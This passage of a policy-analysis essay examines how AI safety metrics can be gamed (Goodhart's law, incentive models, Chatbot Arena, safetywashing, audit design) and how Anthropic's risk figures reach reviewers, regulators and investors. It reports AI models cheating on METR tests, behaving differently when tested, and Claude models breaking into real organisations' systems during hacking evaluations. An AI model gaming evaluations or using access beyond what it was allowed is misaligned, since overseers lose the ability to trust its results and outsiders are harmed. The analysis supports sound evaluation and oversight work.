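Two of the disagreements are real, because they concern the same quantity. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 and the staff's estimate of 4 for how much Mythos Preview helped can't both be right if the staff meant uplift in his strong sense. The uplift needed to double progress also can't be both 5.3 and 40, and this disagreement matters more for the threshold. Kwa thinks uplift could reach 3.5 within about a year, so Anthropic may be fairly close to the threshold on his or Greenblatt's numbers but is far from it on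 its own. Kwa also notes that Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate of overall acceleration, so outsiders can't tell where the difference comes from.

The official threshold also leaves out acceleration from growth in computing power, unless automation is behind the faster progress. Kwa considers a case in which the computing power available for research grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift rises to 3.5. On the formula he uses, the uplift makes research twice as fast and the extra chips make it another 2.5 times as fast (8^0.45), for a total of 5.1. Anthropic has a reason to separate the two, since buying chips doesn't make AI progress self-reinforcing. But a government would have less time to prepare whichever input was responsible.

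Progress at 1.9 times the normal rate would not cross the threshold either, even if AI had clearly caused it. Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. The automation index is an obvious candidate, as long as someone other than Claude checks the ratings.

Anthropic could also be slow to detect that it has crossed the threshold if it waits to observe the change. One model above the trend proves little, as Mythos Preview showed, and by the time several models have confirmed a new trend, the company may have been on it for a year. The policy therefore lets Anthropic act when it expects progress to double. That expectation has to be based on estimates of uplift and automation like the ones above, and the threshold doesn't specify which estimates to use.

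## How developers can game a fixed metric

Anthropic's threshold for automated research leaves the company a lot of room for judgement. A more exact metric would leave less, but developers would then know which number to target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

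### Four ways a metric fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, is selection on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates are usually worse at it than their height suggests.

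Suppose an AI developer trains many versions of a model. The versions' true risk scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 10. The developer releases a version that scored 30, which is 20 points better than the average. On average, only 5² / (5² + 10²), or a fifth, of that improvement is real, so the model's expected true score is 46. Anyone who knows the two standard deviations can make this correction.

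A metric can also fail at extreme values (extremal Goodhart), because a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may not hold outside it. Developers often train models to score well on a reward model, a program trained to predict how people would rate an answer, including how harmless they would find it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as they optimised harder, the reward model's score kept rising, while the "true" quality of the answers peaked and then fell. They measured true quality with another reward model that stood in for human raters, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, so the turning point could come earlier or later with real people.

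In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, developers with careful safety teams may publish longer system cards. If a regulator scored developers by the length of their system cards, developers would write longer ones but would not necessarily do more testing.

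In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately works against the metric. For example, a developer might train its model to fail the known hacking tasks. A model can also game the metric itself. Gao and his co-authors thought their models were too weak to manipulate the scoring but expected that later ones might, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests shows that they were right. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

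### A model of the developer's incentives

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in a 1991 paper about employees with several tasks. If an employer rewards only the parts of a job that it can measure, employees may neglect the rest. Teachers who are paid by exam results, for instance, may put less effort into anything the exams don't test.

A small version of their idea applies to safety metrics. A developer puts an amount *a* of effort into real safety and an amount *g* into work that only helps on the test. The metric is *a* + *g*, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. The effort costs the developer *a*²/2 and *kg*²/2, where a higher *k* means that the test is harder to game. Each point on the metric earns the developer a reward *w*, for example through extra customers or fewer restrictions. The developer therefore maximises:

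*w*(*a* + *g*) − *a*²/2 − *kg*²/2

The developer adds each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which is *w*. After *a* units of safety work, the next unit costs *a*, so the developer stops at *a* = *w*. After *g* units of test-specific work, the next unit costs *kg*, so the developer stops at *g* = *w*/*k*.

| Reward per point (*w*) | Difficulty of gaming (*k*) | Real safety (*a*) | Test-specific work (*g*) | Metric |
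|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Doubling the reward doubles real safety but also doubles the gap between the metric and real safety. The metric can also mislead people who compare developers. At a reward of 4, two developers are equally safe, but one scores 12 and the other scores 5 because the second developer finds the test harder to game.

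The outcome is much worse if the developer has a fixed amount of effort to divide between safety and the test. Suppose it has 10 units and used to put them all into safety. The metric is now *a* + 3*g*, so each unit moved from safety to the test loses 1 point and gains 3. The developer therefore moves all 10. The metric rises from 10 to 30, and real safety falls from 10 to 0.

Safety falls because the budget is fixed, and every hour spent on the test is an hour less for safety. When the two kinds of work don't compete for resources, a reward for the metric can't reduce safety.

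Safety falls to zero only because every unit of effort is assumed to add the same amount. If returns diminish instead, so that real safety is √*a* and the metric is √*a* + 3√*g*, the developer keeps 1 unit on safety and moves 9 to the test. The metric rises from 3.2 to 10, and safety falls from 3.2 to 1.

The effect of a reward also depends on what the developer would do without one. In the model with separate costs, it would do no safety work, so any reward helps. In the model with a fixed budget, it was already working only on safety, and the reward drew it away from that work. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure. The fixed budget is probably more realistic in the weeks before a release, when a developer can't quickly add staff or chips. Over several years, it can hire more people for both kinds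 of work.

These calculations assume that every point earns a reward, as on a leaderboard. With a threshold, a developer gains only by getting to the right side of it. In the hacking example, where the threshold is 50 tasks, a developer whose model solves 53 has to lower its score by 4 to escape the duty, while one whose model solves 90 has to lower it by 41. Because the costs above rise with the square of the distance, the larger reduction costs about 105 times as much. Gaming should therefore be most common among developers whose models would otherwise fall just beyond the threshold, as when companies trim a training run to stay under a compute limit.

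### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers improving their scores in this way is on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Its users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

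How much the companies gained is less clear. The researchers simulated the effect, but in one place their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from 20. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

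The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer allowed to discard the lower score still benefits from the noise, at least until enough new votes arrive.

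In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. New votes would remove the part of this gap that was due to luck, but not any real difference in how much voters like the two versions. Arena considers it good that developers can find their best model this way. It is good for customers who share those voters' preferences, but a model that voters like isn't necessarily more accurate or safer.

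Developers can also train models on the questions that Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks. Arena disputes that the result applies to its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. The experiment shows that training for a particular test can raise a model's score on it, but not that any company reached the top of the leaderboard this way.

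Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena's standing depends on people trusting its ratings. Arena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. As a partial remedy, it announced that if a developer has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

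### Safety scores that rise with ability

If a safety test mainly measures general ability, a developer can also improve its score without doing any safety work, just by training a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for benchmarks with this weakness. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single ability score for each model, using the weights that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. The paper then checked how closely the ranking of models by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

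| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer, used as a measure of alignment | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
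| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to distinguish from ability tests. Where a safety test's correlation is negative, more capable models did worse on it, so a developer can't improve the score just by training a stronger model.

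The researchers also show how the choice of formula can turn a safety metric into a measure of ability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always says "100%" is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

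A benchmark that correlates highly with ability can still be useful. More capable models may really be less likely to repeat misconceptions, which benefits users. But a developer misleads readers if it presents that improvement as the result of its safety research. Labels don't always prevent this. The bias benchmark BBQ includes a set of questions that its creators meant only as a comparison, and results on that set had a 76.8% correlation with ability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported the set as a safety metric.

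The correlations come from models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and may have changed since. But indirect measures were still common in the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed in 2026. Other researchers have recently looked for metrics that are harder to game.

### Audits that allow for gaming

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a metric for auditing online platforms' recommendations. Suppose a regulator uses an automatic detector to score each recommended post from 0 to 1 for harm and approves the platform if the average is at most 0.20. Detectors can be sensitive to wording, captions and thumbnails, so one version of a harmful post might score 0.95 and another 0.15. If the platform recommends only the version that scores 0.15, it passes the audit even though everything it recommends is harmful.

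To prevent this, Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor publish which versions count as equivalent and give every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the post then score 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by switching between them.

The new metric also limits how much harm a platform that passes can do. In their example there are three groups of harmful posts, with top scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Every harmful recommendation therefore scores at least 0.85. If the average over all recommendations is 0.20, at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of them can be harmful. The general formula is:

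harmful share ≤ metric / α + η

Here α is the lowest of the harmful groups' top scores, and η is a limit on the harm the auditor could miss by grouping or labelling posts wrongly.

They tested the new metric on 500 randomly generated sets of posts, with a platform that chose whatever benefited it most while passing the audit. When the regulator scored each version separately, all of the platform's recommendations were harmful, compared with an average of 11.6% under the new metric. The scores and benefits were invented, so the experiment shows that the loophole can be large, but not how often real platforms use it.

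The guarantee depends on the quality of the detector and the groups. If the detector gives every version of some harmful post a score of 0.05 or less, the formula allows a harmful share of up to 400%, which is no limit. The auditor also can't use its average error rate for η, because a platform could recommend only the one post the auditor labelled wrongly. The guarantee doesn't cover new versions outside the published rules or lobbying over the rules.

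An AI tester could borrow the method by writing several versions of each hacking task and counting the task as solved if the model solves any of them. Training the model to fail only some versions would then not lower its score.

A fixed metric covers only the tasks that the tester has thought of. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, examines what happens to the tasks left out. In the paper's model, nobody cheats, and the developer does get better at the tasks it expects to face. But if the tester publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that no such list can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves out tasks that matter.

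If the tester instead draws tasks at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks the set might contain, which could include dangers the tester has never considered. This advantage shrinks as the developer sees more of the tasks. In the paper's formula, the upper limit on the loss to society is proportional to *n* / (*n* + *N*), where *N* is the total number of tasks and *n* is the number revealed. With 400 tasks, revealing 4 in each round brings this fraction to 9% after ten rounds, and revealing 32 brings it to 44%. But a test with only 4 tasks gives a much noisier score than one with 32.

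The tester can slow or reverse the decline by finding out what its test has missed and adding it. The researchers simulated this using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The loss kept growing if the tester never corrected its choice of tasks, but rose at first and then fell if it did. The simulated developer was perfectly strategic, and a real one may be slower to exploit what it learns. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, which is a serious drawback for an official metric.

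### When a target metric stays useful

A metric can remain useful after people start aiming for it, so Goodhart's law is false if taken literally. In the effort model with separate costs, for example, a higher reward makes the developer safer. Choosing models by their scores can also keep working, depending on the kind of errors the test makes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) by treating a metric as the real goal plus an error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that are related to the goal. If both the goal and the error are normally distributed, and somebody selects only models that score at least *m* points above average, the average real gain for large *m* is about:

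*m* × (*V* + *C*) / (*V* + *E* + 2*C*)

*V* is the variance of real safety, *E* the variance of the error and *C* the covariance between them. Suppose real safety has a standard deviation of 10, the error has one of 5, and the two are unrelated. The real gain is then 100 / 125, or 80%, of the apparent gain, whatever score the selector requires. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. Among the very highest scorers, however, the metric's correlation with real safety falls towards zero. The selector can still use it to pick out a safe group of models, but not to identify the safest one.

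Selection can reduce real safety if the error varies more than real safety does and the two move in opposite directions, perhaps because the developers of the least safe models work hardest on the test. With variances of 25 for safety and 100 for the error, and a covariance of −30, the formula gives −5 / 65, so real safety would fall by about 1 point for every 13 points gained on the metric.

Rare but very large errors are another danger. Suppose a safety test, where higher scores are better, measures safety exactly except for a bug that adds 40 points to the scores of the 1% of models that exploit it. Real safety averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, both among models that exploit the bug and among those that don't.

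| Pass mark | Share of passing models that exploit the bug | Average real safety of passing models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 64 |
| 70 | 30% | 67 |
| 80 | 86% | 57 |

Raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 selects safer models, but raising it to 80 selects mostly models that exploit the bug. A tester who has time to check only a few results should therefore start with the highest-scoring ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the decline can go further if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In their example, large errors also tend to occur where real safety is low, and real safety falls towards its minimum as the selector raises the required score.

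An AI system that searches for high scores is more likely to find such errors as it becomes more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines an AI agent that pursues an imperfect description of what people want. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent would cause a catastrophe unless the description contained an astronomical amount of information. But under certain conditions, a sufficiently limited agent would improve on the present situation by following the same description. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. A test that was a good training target for one generation of models may therefore be a bad one for the next.

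## Which figures reach reviewers, regulators, investors and the public

Most readers never see the full result of a safety test, even when nobody has gamed it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, after a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. Outside reviewers, Congress, investors and the public each received a different account of the break-ins, and some of the accounts supported different conclusions.

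### From 141,000 transcripts to one word

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. The company used an AI-driven search to go through roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, found three break-ins and announced them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found its mistake only because it was preparing to give an outsider the raw records, and someone who had received the July summary could not have spotted it.

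Anthropic gave Congress a more reassuring account. In a letter, it called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Casar and his colleagues complained that Anthropic had also withheld information they had requested. They asked for a complete timeline, the results of experiments the company had described, and METR's full findings. Anthropic had told them that the earliest break-in was in April, but it later found one from three months earlier.

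By August, however, Anthropic was citing such incidents as its reason for raising the misalignment rating to "low". A legislator who had read only the letter would have thought the problem was a badly configured test. In a later system card, Anthropic summarised the change in one sentence, saying it "reflects our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". A customer couldn't learn from that sentence how many break-ins there were or what the models did.

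The one-word rating also omits a disagreement within Anthropic. The company asked a Claude model with access to internal documents and messages to review the draft. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic published this review as part of the risk report, but someone who sees only the rating can't tell whether the decision was close or unanimous.

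### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting its intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from the public and protecting somebody's privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason.

Anthropic may now be showing the full text of its reports to fewer employees. In April 2026, it gave its technical employees in general access to everything it had redacted from a report on Claude Mythos Preview. Since July, its policy has required it to share an unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, while the rest of its regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic expects those who see the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much. But employees also have a financial interest in the company's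 reputation. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a public reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic says none of its models has crossed that threshold, so it could redact a report heavily today without having to commission a review. GovAI criticised these conditions as narrow and wrote that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework".

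According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors, has also been able to request a review since April 2026. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

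The trust had not used its power when the August report came out, Mowshowitz notes. The outside reviews that did take place in 2026 were ones that no rule required. One of them is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October. Its terms were weaker than those the policy sets for a required review:

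| | Review required by the policy | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The report, with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else |
| What the reviewer may publish | Anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review | Only what Anthropic approves, since it could veto the review or redact any part |
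| When | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of sending the report | About two months after the public version |

Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. A veto can still lead reviewers to soften their criticism in advance, though there is no sign that this happened here. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

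METR has sometimes seen more than the public. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave it all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). For its review of the February 2026 report, METR could draw on material from an earlier review, including five passages never made public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

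A reviewer with the full text can at least judge what the public is missing. Anthropic redacted an entire incident from the August report. The Claude model that reviewed the draft considered the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that the company could have published an abstract version of it. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. The trust could ask an outside reviewer to decide whether the redaction was justified.

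But even an unredacted report leaves out what the company doesn't know. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, because a setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. It has since raised the rating to low.

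Anthropic later had Claude check the affected conversations, and Claude flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate safety exercises, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, the company said that finding the gap made it think it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. Nobody had hidden the gap from reviewers, but they could have found it only by examining Anthropic's systems.

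### What the law makes public

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice also distinguish between the public and the authorities. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. For the largest developers, the main requirements are:

| | Public | Authorities only |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of the risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents |
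| Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework, the full report on each model and reports of serious incidents |

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can compare the two versions. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

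The public can't request the incident reports under California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized summary each year. The authorities may not hear about incidents like the break-ins either. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so Anthropic probably didn't have to report the break-ins on that ground.

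Anthropic publishes more than the two laws require it to make public. GovAI considers the contents of Anthropic's risk reports broadly similar to what SB 53 and the Code require developers to send to the authorities. Anthropic publishes these reports voluntarily, so it could stop or publish less.

The word "catastrophic" also means different things in a risk report and in a document written for SB 53. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. SB 53's threshold is far lower. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways. An autonomous AI cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would be catastrophic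 under the law but probably not under the policy. Readers can therefore infer little about the chance of such an attack from a "low" catastrophic risk in a risk report, especially since cyberattacks are not one of the report's core threats.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It was the first company devoted solely to AI to go public. To sell the shares, it had to file a document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describing the risks to investors. OpenAI had not yet gone public, so investors could not compare risk statements from a completed offering with OpenAI's system cards.

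Anthropic's filing had about 100 pages on risks, according to *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. The company disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, in some cases gaining administrator access and reading private information. It also warned that models might try to manipulate their tests and hide their behaviour, and that such incidents could bring lawsuits or investigations even if nobody was harmed. NPR quotes the company's warning that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would be adequate, or that it would "correctly identify which capabilities require restriction".

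These warnings are consistent with a "low" rating, though they sound much more alarming, because a risk can be low without anyone being able to rule it out. The documents have different purposes. In a risk report, Anthropic has to explain why it is reasonable to keep developing and releasing its models, so it has a reason to find the risk acceptable. In a share offering, leaving out a known risk can expose a company to lawsuits from investors, while adding another warning does it little harm. Readers can therefore learn more from the filing about what could go wrong, and more from the risk report about how likely Anthropic thinks it is. Investors who read the filing learned more about the break-ins than customers who read the summary in the system card.

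### Reasons to withhold figures

The best reason to restrict a safety figure is that its details could help someone cause harm. If a developer published exactly which steps in making a weapon its model could help with, it would give attackers a guide to using the model. Developers can often publish the conclusion and withhold the method, a compromise the Claude reviewer suggested for the redacted incident.

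Test questions also lose their value when they become public, because they can end up in a model's training data. This can happen even inside a company. The Claude reviewer pointed out that Anthropic's system for keeping such material out of training had repeatedly failed and some tests had leaked in. Protecting commercial or personal information is a weaker reason to withhold a risk figure, because a developer can usually remove a customer's name or a training method and still report the figure.

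Competition between developers is a harder case. A company may keep a large jump in capability secret to avoid encouraging its competitors to hurry, but it also benefits commercially from the secrecy, so outsiders can't easily tell which reason led it to stay silent. They face the same problem with any broad category of redaction, because the label "commercially sensitive" can be accurate even when a passage was removed because it was embarrassing.

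The main objections are that a developer can publish only the results it likes and that outsiders cannot check the results it publishes. A reviewer who sees the redacted text can judge whether the redactions change the conclusions, which helps with the first objection, but only for results included in the report. Addressing the second requires access to the tests or the model, which METR did not have for its October review.

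### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that selective disclosure shouldn't work if sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, because buyers should treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

Suppose every AI developer tests its model for risk, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. Customers assume that a developer that publishes no score has the average, 50, so every developer that scored below 50 publishes. Customers infer that the rest scored between 50 and 100 and expect 75, so the developers between 50 and 75 publish too. The expected score of the rest rises to 87.5, and this continues until only a developer with a score of 100 has nothing to gain by publishing.

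The argument fails if customers don't know whether a developer ran the test, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose only 75% of developers ran it, and the others can't prove that they didn't. Developers would then publish scores below about 67 and hide higher ones. Half of the silent developers never ran the test, and their models would average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average 83. Customers therefore expect a score of 67 from any silent developer, so a model that scored 95 looks 28 points safer than it is.

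If a share *p* of developers ran the test, they stay silent above a score of 100 × (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*:

| Share of developers that ran the test | Developers hide scores above | Share of tested developers that hide their score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 75% | 67 | 33% |
| 90% | 76 | 24% |
| 99% | 91 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | None |

Developers with the worst scores can hide them if customers have even a small doubt about whether a developer ran the test. Even if 99% of developers ran it, 9% of those would hide their scores, and customers would overestimate nearly all of the hidden scores.

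When an AI developer doesn't publish a test result, readers often can't tell whether the result was bad. The developer may not have run the test, or may have a good reason to withhold the result, and outsiders don't know about many of the tests that developers run. Readers may also disagree about what counts as a bad result. If a developer doesn't publish the result of a hacking test, a regulator may suspect that the model did too well, while an investor may suspect that it did badly.

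### Assessors, internal models and research automation

An evaluator who works inside the company can find out which tests it ran. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI developers host evaluators from outside organisations, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever other companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Anthropic then described giving evaluators more access than METR had for its October review. METR had agreed to that review before the announcement.

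With enough access, such an assessor could have asked in February which parts of Anthropic's traffic the biological filters didn't cover, or compared the search for break-ins with the full set of transcripts. But working alongside a company's staff every day may make an assessor more sympathetic to them, and an assessing organisation that needs continued access has a reason not to offend the company. The right to publish matters as much as access. If the company can veto what assessors write, its managers will get better advice, but the public will still depend on the company's own account.

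Assessors could also examine models that a company uses internally and never releases. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. GovAI welcomed the coverage of internal models in Anthropic's risk reports, since a model can be dangerous before its public release.

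The August report disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Readers who saw only the index would have missed this larger gain in the ability that matters most for a model used inside an AI company.

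Anthropic makes these disclosures under a voluntary policy and judges for itself when a model is risky enough to warrant them. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company for writing a separate compliance framework that he says has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services should still receive regular summaries of the risk from internal use, but the public will not.

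Measures of research automation raise the same question of who should see them. METR has asked Anthropic to report early signs of acceleration, and the company now publishes the share of its research that Claude leads. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and publish noteworthy findings subject to outside review. This logging would begin only after the acceleration it is meant to reveal was already under way.

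If developers published such measures earlier, governments would have more time to prepare, but competitors would learn how much automation was helping and might speed up their own. Sharing the figures confidentially with a regulator would reduce that risk. The regulator could then publish a combined figure for the industry, as California plans to do for safety incidents. With only a few leading developers, however, each could subtract its own figure and make a good guess at the others'.

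## What happened with dual metrics in banking, company accounts and car emissions

AI developers haven't been publishing risk reports long enough for anyone to measure how accurate their figures are. Banks, listed companies and carmakers have had two sets of figures for decades, and researchers have checked these against loan defaults, later cash flows and fuel use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. The evidence from these three fields mostly supports that scepticism, though some remedies worked better than others.

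### Banks' own risk models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the first Basel agreement, an international standard from 1988, the required amount hardly depended on the borrower. A loan to any ordinary company had a risk weight of 100%, so with a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a €1 million loan needed €80,000 of capital. Banks had a reason to lend to riskier companies, because those companies paid more interest and the loans needed no more capital.

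Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weights with their own models. The main input is the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. If the model produces a weight of 50%, the same loan needs only €40,000 of capital. The reported probability is the official metric, and a bank saves money by understating it. Its shareholders keep most of the gain, and the public may bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

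The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which wrote the agreement, foresaw this and included a use test, which bars a bank from building a model just to calculate its capital requirement. The model's ratings must also play "an essential role" in approving loans, managing risk, allocating capital and governing the bank. The committee explains in *The IRB Use Test* (2006) that a bank that uses an estimate only for regulation has a reason to make it low and little reason to keep it accurate. If the bank also uses the estimate in its own lending decisions, errors cost it money.

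The test allows a bank to use different numbers for different purposes. For example, regulators want to know how much a bank would lose on a defaulted loan in a recession, while a bank pricing a five-year loan needs the chance of default over all five years. The bank must document such differences and show its supervisor that they are reasonable, so in effect it must reconcile its official and internal figures. Supervisors may be concerned if the official estimates use worse data than the internal ones, or if nobody at the bank would notice the official estimates getting less accurate. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), a chapter of its current guidelines, keeps the test.

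### Did the use test keep the estimates honest?

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) concluded from German loan records that banks had systematically underreported risk, especially the banks that gained most from doing so. Their 2021 working paper of the same title gives detailed figures.

Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 chose to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so for several years these banks held capital based on their own estimates for some loans and on fixed weights for others. They estimated default probabilities for both kinds of loan.

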